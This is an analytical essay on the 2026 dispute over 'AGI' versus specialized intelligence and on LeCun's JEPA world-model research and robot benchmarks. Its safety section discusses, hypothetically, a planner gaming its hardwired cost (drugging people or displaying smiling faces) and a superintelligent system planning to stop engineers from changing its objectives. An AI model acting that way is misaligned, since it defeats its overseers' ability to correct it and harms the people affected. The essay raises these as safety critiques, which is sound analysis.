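Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argue in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They therefore see no need to replace AGI with a new goal. According to Johnson's university article, they define general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. Their definition does not require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike design.

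The four scholars grade the evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly the level of a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The second tier requires expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They say frontier LLMs have reached the first two tiers.

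Chen says, "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." LeCun could accept that sentence, because he denies that individual humans possess general intelligence, but he disputes that LLMs can do what humans can. The four scholars answer the objection that LLMs have no body with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. His example shows that a being can be intelligent without being able to move much. But Hawking had experience of the physical world, so his example doesn't show that intelligence is possible without it.

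The two papers also disagree about learning speed. Chen and colleagues object to requiring instant learning before calling a machine intelligent, since nobody requires it of individual humans. They think speed may result from general intelligence, while Goldfeder and colleagues use it to measure intelligence.

Google DeepMind also keeps the term "AGI", but wants to measure progress toward it before declaring it achieved. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs (including movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

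Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each of the ten faculties, they would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the framework calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Kahn reads the framework as requiring at least the median on all ten for AGI, but it does not set a pass mark.

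This approach answers some of the objections in the SAI paper by defining "general" as breadth relative to people and producing a profile that developers can act on. Burnell and colleagues also expect AI to have abilities outside their list, such as perception by laser, and plan to revise it. They evaluate a system together with its modules and built-in tools, and point out that the brain also has modules. So an AI that used one component for proteins and another for laundry could still count as general.

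However, DeepMind's framework is not ready for use because it lacks good tests for several faculties, including learning. This is a bigger problem for SAI than for DeepMind, since learning is SAI's only measure.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the No Free Lunch study by Goldblum and colleagues, made the more limited claim in July 2026 that AI had passed a common-sense version of AGI for problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun replied by pointing to self-driving cars, domestic robots and cats. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had made a similar case at the World Economic Forum in January. He said LLMs succeed "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but the field still had no domestic robots and no level-five cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person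 could.

A cat does not solve problems on paper, so LeCun's reply does not refute Wilson's limited claim. The reply also fits oddly with the SAI paper. If, as the paper argues, one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, then an AI lawyer's inability to drive is not a flaw. LeCun could fairly answer that he is criticizing the whole field, because nobody had built a satisfactory driver or housekeeper, specialized or not. But that criticism concerns what AI can do, and it would be just as good if he called the goal AGI.

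### Timelines and danger

The forecasts at the same meeting did not match the sides in the dispute over the word "AGI" either. Hassabis, who defends the word, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. He also said that models built exactly like today's would not get there, so he shares part of LeCun's doubt about LLMs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Later results in mathematics give his forecast some support. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

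Changing the goal can change the forecast even if the technology develops in the same way. A system that matched the median adult in all ten of DeepMind's faculties might count as AGI but still be unable to learn to outperform the best surgeon or violinist, as an SAI must. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2030 and SAI in 2035 based on the same view of how quickly the technology will improve.

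Goldfeder and colleagues hope a better term will calm the debate over AI's dangers, which they think owes more to terminology than to evidence. But the fears they list (mass unemployment, loss of human agency and subordination to machines) don't depend on AI being general in their strict sense. An SAI that could learn to exceed people at any task could replace them at any job. It might even be harder to control, because it learns quickly and could acquire a dangerous skill after its developers had finished testing it.

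Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, such as how readily it takes risks and how well its values fit with human ones. Their framework does not measure propensities, and the definition of SAI does not include them.

The preference for specialists could support a better safety argument than the change of name does. A program that can only predict the shapes of proteins cannot persuade anyone to hand over a password. But by definition, an SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, including persuasion.

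## World models and JEPA, the research program behind the name

LeCun's technical program starts from an objection to how language models generate text. An LLM produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token independently has a probability e of introducing an error from which the answer cannot recover. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)^n. If e is 0.01, the probability is 37 percent after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. LeCun showed the formula in a lecture at Harvard in March 2024. Goldfeder and colleagues repeated its conclusion in 2026, writing that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

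### Errors that add up

The algebra is correct, but both of its assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent. An LLM that gets one token in 100 wrong makes an average of one error per 100-token answer. If its errors come in clusters of 20, perhaps because it misread the question, only one answer in 20 contains errors, so 95 percent of answers are correct instead of the 37 percent expected if errors were independent.

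Models can also recover from errors, for instance by rereading their work or running the code they wrote. If a model catches 99 of every 100 errors and redoes those steps, e falls to about 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 percent to about 90 percent. The decline is still exponential, so any such system will fail at a long enough task. How long the task must be depends on e, which researchers have to measure.

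The long tasks of 2026 suggest that e can be very small after correction. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took more than four days of machine work, and it would have failed if one step in a hundred had contained an uncorrected error. LeCun could reply that the proof-checking language Lean caught many of the mistakes, and that a team of agents trying different approaches is doing a kind of search, which he has always said LLMs need. That is fair, but then his formula applies only to a model that writes without checking its work, and hardly anyone would give such a model a long task.

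### The 2022 design

LeCun's alternative is the design in his 2022 position paper. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six modules, and lecture slides from Temple University summarize what each one does. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts the states that might follow. The cost module measures the system's "discomfort", and the actor looks for the sequence of actions that will keep it low. A short-term memory keeps track of current and predicted states, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

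LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change the predicted discomfort. It can then improve a plan by working backward from that discomfort to the actions that would cause it.

The systems LeCun and his colleagues have built since then implement only part of this design. They have perception, a world model and a simple planner, but no configurator, and their cost function is usually just the distance to a goal.

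### How a JEPA learns and plans

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is LeCun's method for training the perception module and the world model. For a video of a robot at work, one training step goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current frame into an embedding, a list of numbers.
2. A predictor takes that embedding and the robot's next action, and predicts the embedding of the next frame.
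3. The encoder turns the real next frame into an embedding, and training adjusts both networks to bring the prediction closer to it.

A JEPA predicts an embedding of the next frame rather than the frame itself. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade, which is hopeless, while a JEPA can leave the blades out of its embedding and keep the path of a moving ball.

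This freedom to leave things out causes JEPA's best-known problem, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives every frame the same embedding, the prediction error is zero, but the model has learned nothing. For years researchers prevented collapse with tricks that worked for reasons no one fully understood, such as comparing predictions with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

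Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replaced the tricks with a second term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. LeCun is one of the authors. The loss is

‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖² + λ × SIGReg,

where λ sets the weight of the second term, normally 0.1. SIGReg measures how far a batch of embeddings is from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to many dimensions. Testing this directly is hard with 192 dimensions, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random lines and checks whether the points on each line form a bell curve. (If the points form the right bell curve along every possible line, the whole distribution is Gaussian.) A collapsed encoder puts all its points in one place on every line, which incurs a large penalty. When Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained LeWorldModel without SIGReg, a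 linear readout could recover nothing from its embeddings.

To plan, LeWorldModel needs an image of the goal. In Push-T, a standard simulated test, the goal is a block in a certain position. The encoder produces embeddings for the current view and the goal image. The planner generates random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates the embedding that each would lead to. The planner keeps the sequences that end nearest to the goal's embedding, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats. The system then carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and plans again from the resulting view.

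### Results on robots and in simulation

V-JEPA 2 is the largest test of the approach on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict the embeddings of those parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with records of the arm's movements. They used the resulting model to control arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data.

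They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behavior, and Cosmos, a model that generates video. They tested all three in the second lab, with success rates based on ten trials:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 10% | 0% |
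| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidates. At that rate, a single pick-and-place with Cosmos takes over an hour.

This is good evidence that predicting embeddings takes less computation than generating video, and the results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data. But the comparison with Cosmos may overstate V-JEPA 2's advantage, because Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos and had to adapt it themselves. V-JEPA 2 also had human help that matters for LeCun's larger claims. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. For pick-and-place, they also broke the task into steps, which LeCun wants machines to do themselves. They gave the model pictures of two intermediate stages as well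 as the final goal, and switched between them on a fixed schedule.

LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. It beat DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier JEPA, on Push-T and on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target pose. DINO-WM did better on a 3D task with a cube, and both models did better than LeWorldModel in Two-Room, the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple environment has too little variety to match the high-dimensional Gaussian that SIGReg requires.

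Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) later compared the models on a common set of tests in *stable-worldmodel*. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 94 percent of the time, DINO-WM 92 percent and PLDM 78 percent. On the cube task, LeWorldModel succeeded 72 percent of the time and DINO-WM 86 percent. A policy that imitated expert demonstrations without a world model reached 84 percent on the cube task, so planning with a world model is not yet clearly better than imitation.

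*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on how much a JEPA's training error can reduce its chance of reaching a goal, and that limit grows in proportion to the number of steps in the plan. LeCun's formula for LLMs behaves similarly at first, since the chance of at least one error in n steps is about n × e while that product is small. So compounding error is a problem for JEPAs too, and they deal with it as LLM agents do, by checking the result and trying again.

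Fu and colleagues made progress on long plans by training a JEPA to propose actions as well as predict their effects, so its search starts from sensible plans instead of random ones. It succeeded 93.5 percent of the time across ten simulated tasks, versus 50.9 percent for LeWorldModel. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, success fell to 46.2 percent for their model and 10.9 percent for LeWorldModel. A hundred steps is short for an LLM agent, though moving blocks using camera images is a different kind of problem.

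### What the embeddings capture

A JEPA could predict its own embeddings perfectly and still represent the world inaccurately. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, a May 2026 preprint by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, proves that this cannot happen under certain conditions. It studies LeJEPA, a version without a predictor, which pulls the embeddings of successive views together while SIGReg keeps the overall distribution Gaussian.

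Suppose a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, determine what the camera sees. If these variables are independent and Gaussian, and each moves partway back toward its average between views while picking up random noise, then the best possible encoder recovers them exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. This is because distorting the variables makes the embeddings of successive views less alike. If each variable has a correlation of 0.9 between one view and the next, then an embedding that depends on it linearly also does. A purely quadratic component has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. Training favors similar embeddings for successive views, so it favors a linear encoding.

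Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse, that only Gaussian variables give this guarantee within the broader class of worlds they consider. Their experiment with Reacher shows why that matters. When they trained an encoder on randomly sampled Gaussian poses, a linear fit between the true joint angles and the embeddings explained 95 percent of the variation. When they used poses from an arm competently pursuing goals, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the embeddings.

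This is awkward for a program that aims to build competent agents, because a competent agent spends most of its time in the few situations that are useful to it. Klindt and colleagues recommend training data that resemble a random walk, so the babies LeCun describes throwing toys from their highchairs may be collecting better data than a robot that does its job well.

Maes and colleagues, in the other May preprint, found that current world models are brittle. LeWorldModel had a success rate of 50.8 percent in their initial Push-T setup, which they then varied one factor at a time. Changing the background color reduced the rate to 6 percent, and changing the color, size or shape of the objects reduced it to between 12 and 26 percent. Unlike a new size or shape, a new color cannot alter how a block moves when pushed. The size of the model's prediction errors was also a poor guide to which plans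 would fail, which is worrying for a method that trains by reducing those errors.

*Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports the same weakness and reduces it considerably by predicting a whole trajectory at once instead of step by step. Scale may also help. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests planning with the same kind of small predictor paired with several large, frozen video encoders. With corrupted or partly hidden images, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, while VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing pixels, completed one. The encoders' training data may also differ, but a gap this large is the best evidence so far for LeCun's preference for embeddings over pixels.

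### Rivals that generate pixels

Most researchers who build world models don't use JEPAs. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 papers presenting such systems and classed only five as JEPAs, compared with 63 that use diffusion, the technique behind most image generators. The survey left out work that only learns representations, including some JEPA research. Google DeepMind's Genie learned from unlabeled internet videos to generate two-dimensional game worlds that respond to a player's actions. Dreamer 4 learns a simulation of Minecraft in which an agent can practice. The agent can then act without using the world model, whereas LeWorldModel has to search through its predictions every time it plans.

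Generated video is useful because people can look at it to see what the model predicts, and other systems can train in it. But it can look right even when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe objects that vanish for no reason and collisions that defy physics. They conclude that no current approach can replace a conventional simulator, because none guarantees that its output obeys physical laws, none stays reproducible over long runs, and very few let a user look up an object's state.

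The line between the two camps is also less clear than LeCun's criticism of pixel prediction suggests. In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues listed Dreamer 4 and Genie 2 alongside JEPA as examples of the prediction in embedding space that they recommend. A month later, the LeWorldModel paper, which LeCun also co-wrote, classed Dreamer 4 and Genie among the models that work in pixel space. Each description is defensible because a model can predict compressed codes and still learn those codes by reconstructing images. The two camps disagree about whether that reconstruction helps or is wasted effort.

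Cui and colleagues' theory suggests that whether predicting embeddings works better than predicting the raw input depends on the problem. A smaller embedding discards information that planning might need, but a larger one takes more data to learn, and the raw input is the extreme case of a large embedding. In their experiments, predicting embeddings worked better when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult.

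### Safety by design

LeCun claims that such a system can only pursue the goals people give it. In the 2022 design, this depends on the cost module, which combines a hardwired intrinsic cost that training cannot change with a critic that learns to predict future costs. An engineer would add a safety rule as a term in the cost, so that any plan the system expected to break the rule would score badly.

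Objectives that engineers can read and change would be valuable, but the system applies them to its own predictions, so a rule against hitting people works only if the world model recognizes a person and predicts the collision. A model that fails when the background changes color could also fail when a person wears an unfamiliar coat. Searching for the best plan can make this worse by selecting actions that look good only because the model mispredicts their effects. Maes and colleagues suspect that this is why another planner, TD-MPC2, succeeded only 12 percent of the time on Push-T when it learned from recorded data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of their robot to about 13 centimeters, partly because large actions were unlike most of the model's training data.

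Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2023. He argued that the 2022 design has an unsolved alignment problem because LeCun doesn't explain how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a powerful system care about people. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as satisfaction at perceiving joy in nearby humans. But a program has to detect joy somehow, and a capable planner might find it easier to drug people, or to surround itself with pictures of smiling faces, than to make anyone happy. Hardwiring the wrong cost would only make the system pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

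LeCun's comparison with lawmaking suggests that engineers would find and close such loopholes, as legislators do. That seems reasonable for a robot that moves cups, but it is much less reassuring for a machine more intelligent than its engineers, which might foresee that they would change its objectives and plan to prevent it. Byrnes's objection does not show that LeCun's design is worse than an LLM in this respect, and a readable objective may well be a better starting point. But the design leaves open what to put in the cost module, which is the hard part of the safety problem.

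### Whether specialization supports the program

Goldfeder and colleagues connect LeCun's view of human intelligence only loosely to world models and JEPA. They argue that a system needs strong assumptions about the world to adapt quickly, and that self-supervised learning and world models are promising ways to acquire them. But they say that "SAI doesn't dictate a specific architecture", and they reject the idea of one paradigm for everything.

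The No Free Lunch theorem gives the same limited support. It implies that a learner needs some inductive bias, and JEPA has one, since it favors whatever is predictable. LeWorldModel's poor result in Two-Room may be an example of a bias that helps in rich environments and hurts in a very simple one. But an LLM has inductive biases too, and only experiments, not the theorem, can show which set suits the real world better.

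LeCun's research also aims for breadth. The LeWorldModel paper opens by saying that a central goal of AI is to build agents that acquire skills across diverse tasks with "a single, unified learning paradigm", and it describes its world models as generic and "task-agnostic". It appeared a month after the paper arguing that one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. The two positions are compatible if specialized systems learn their tasks using a broad world model, but then the program depends on breadth as much as on specialization.
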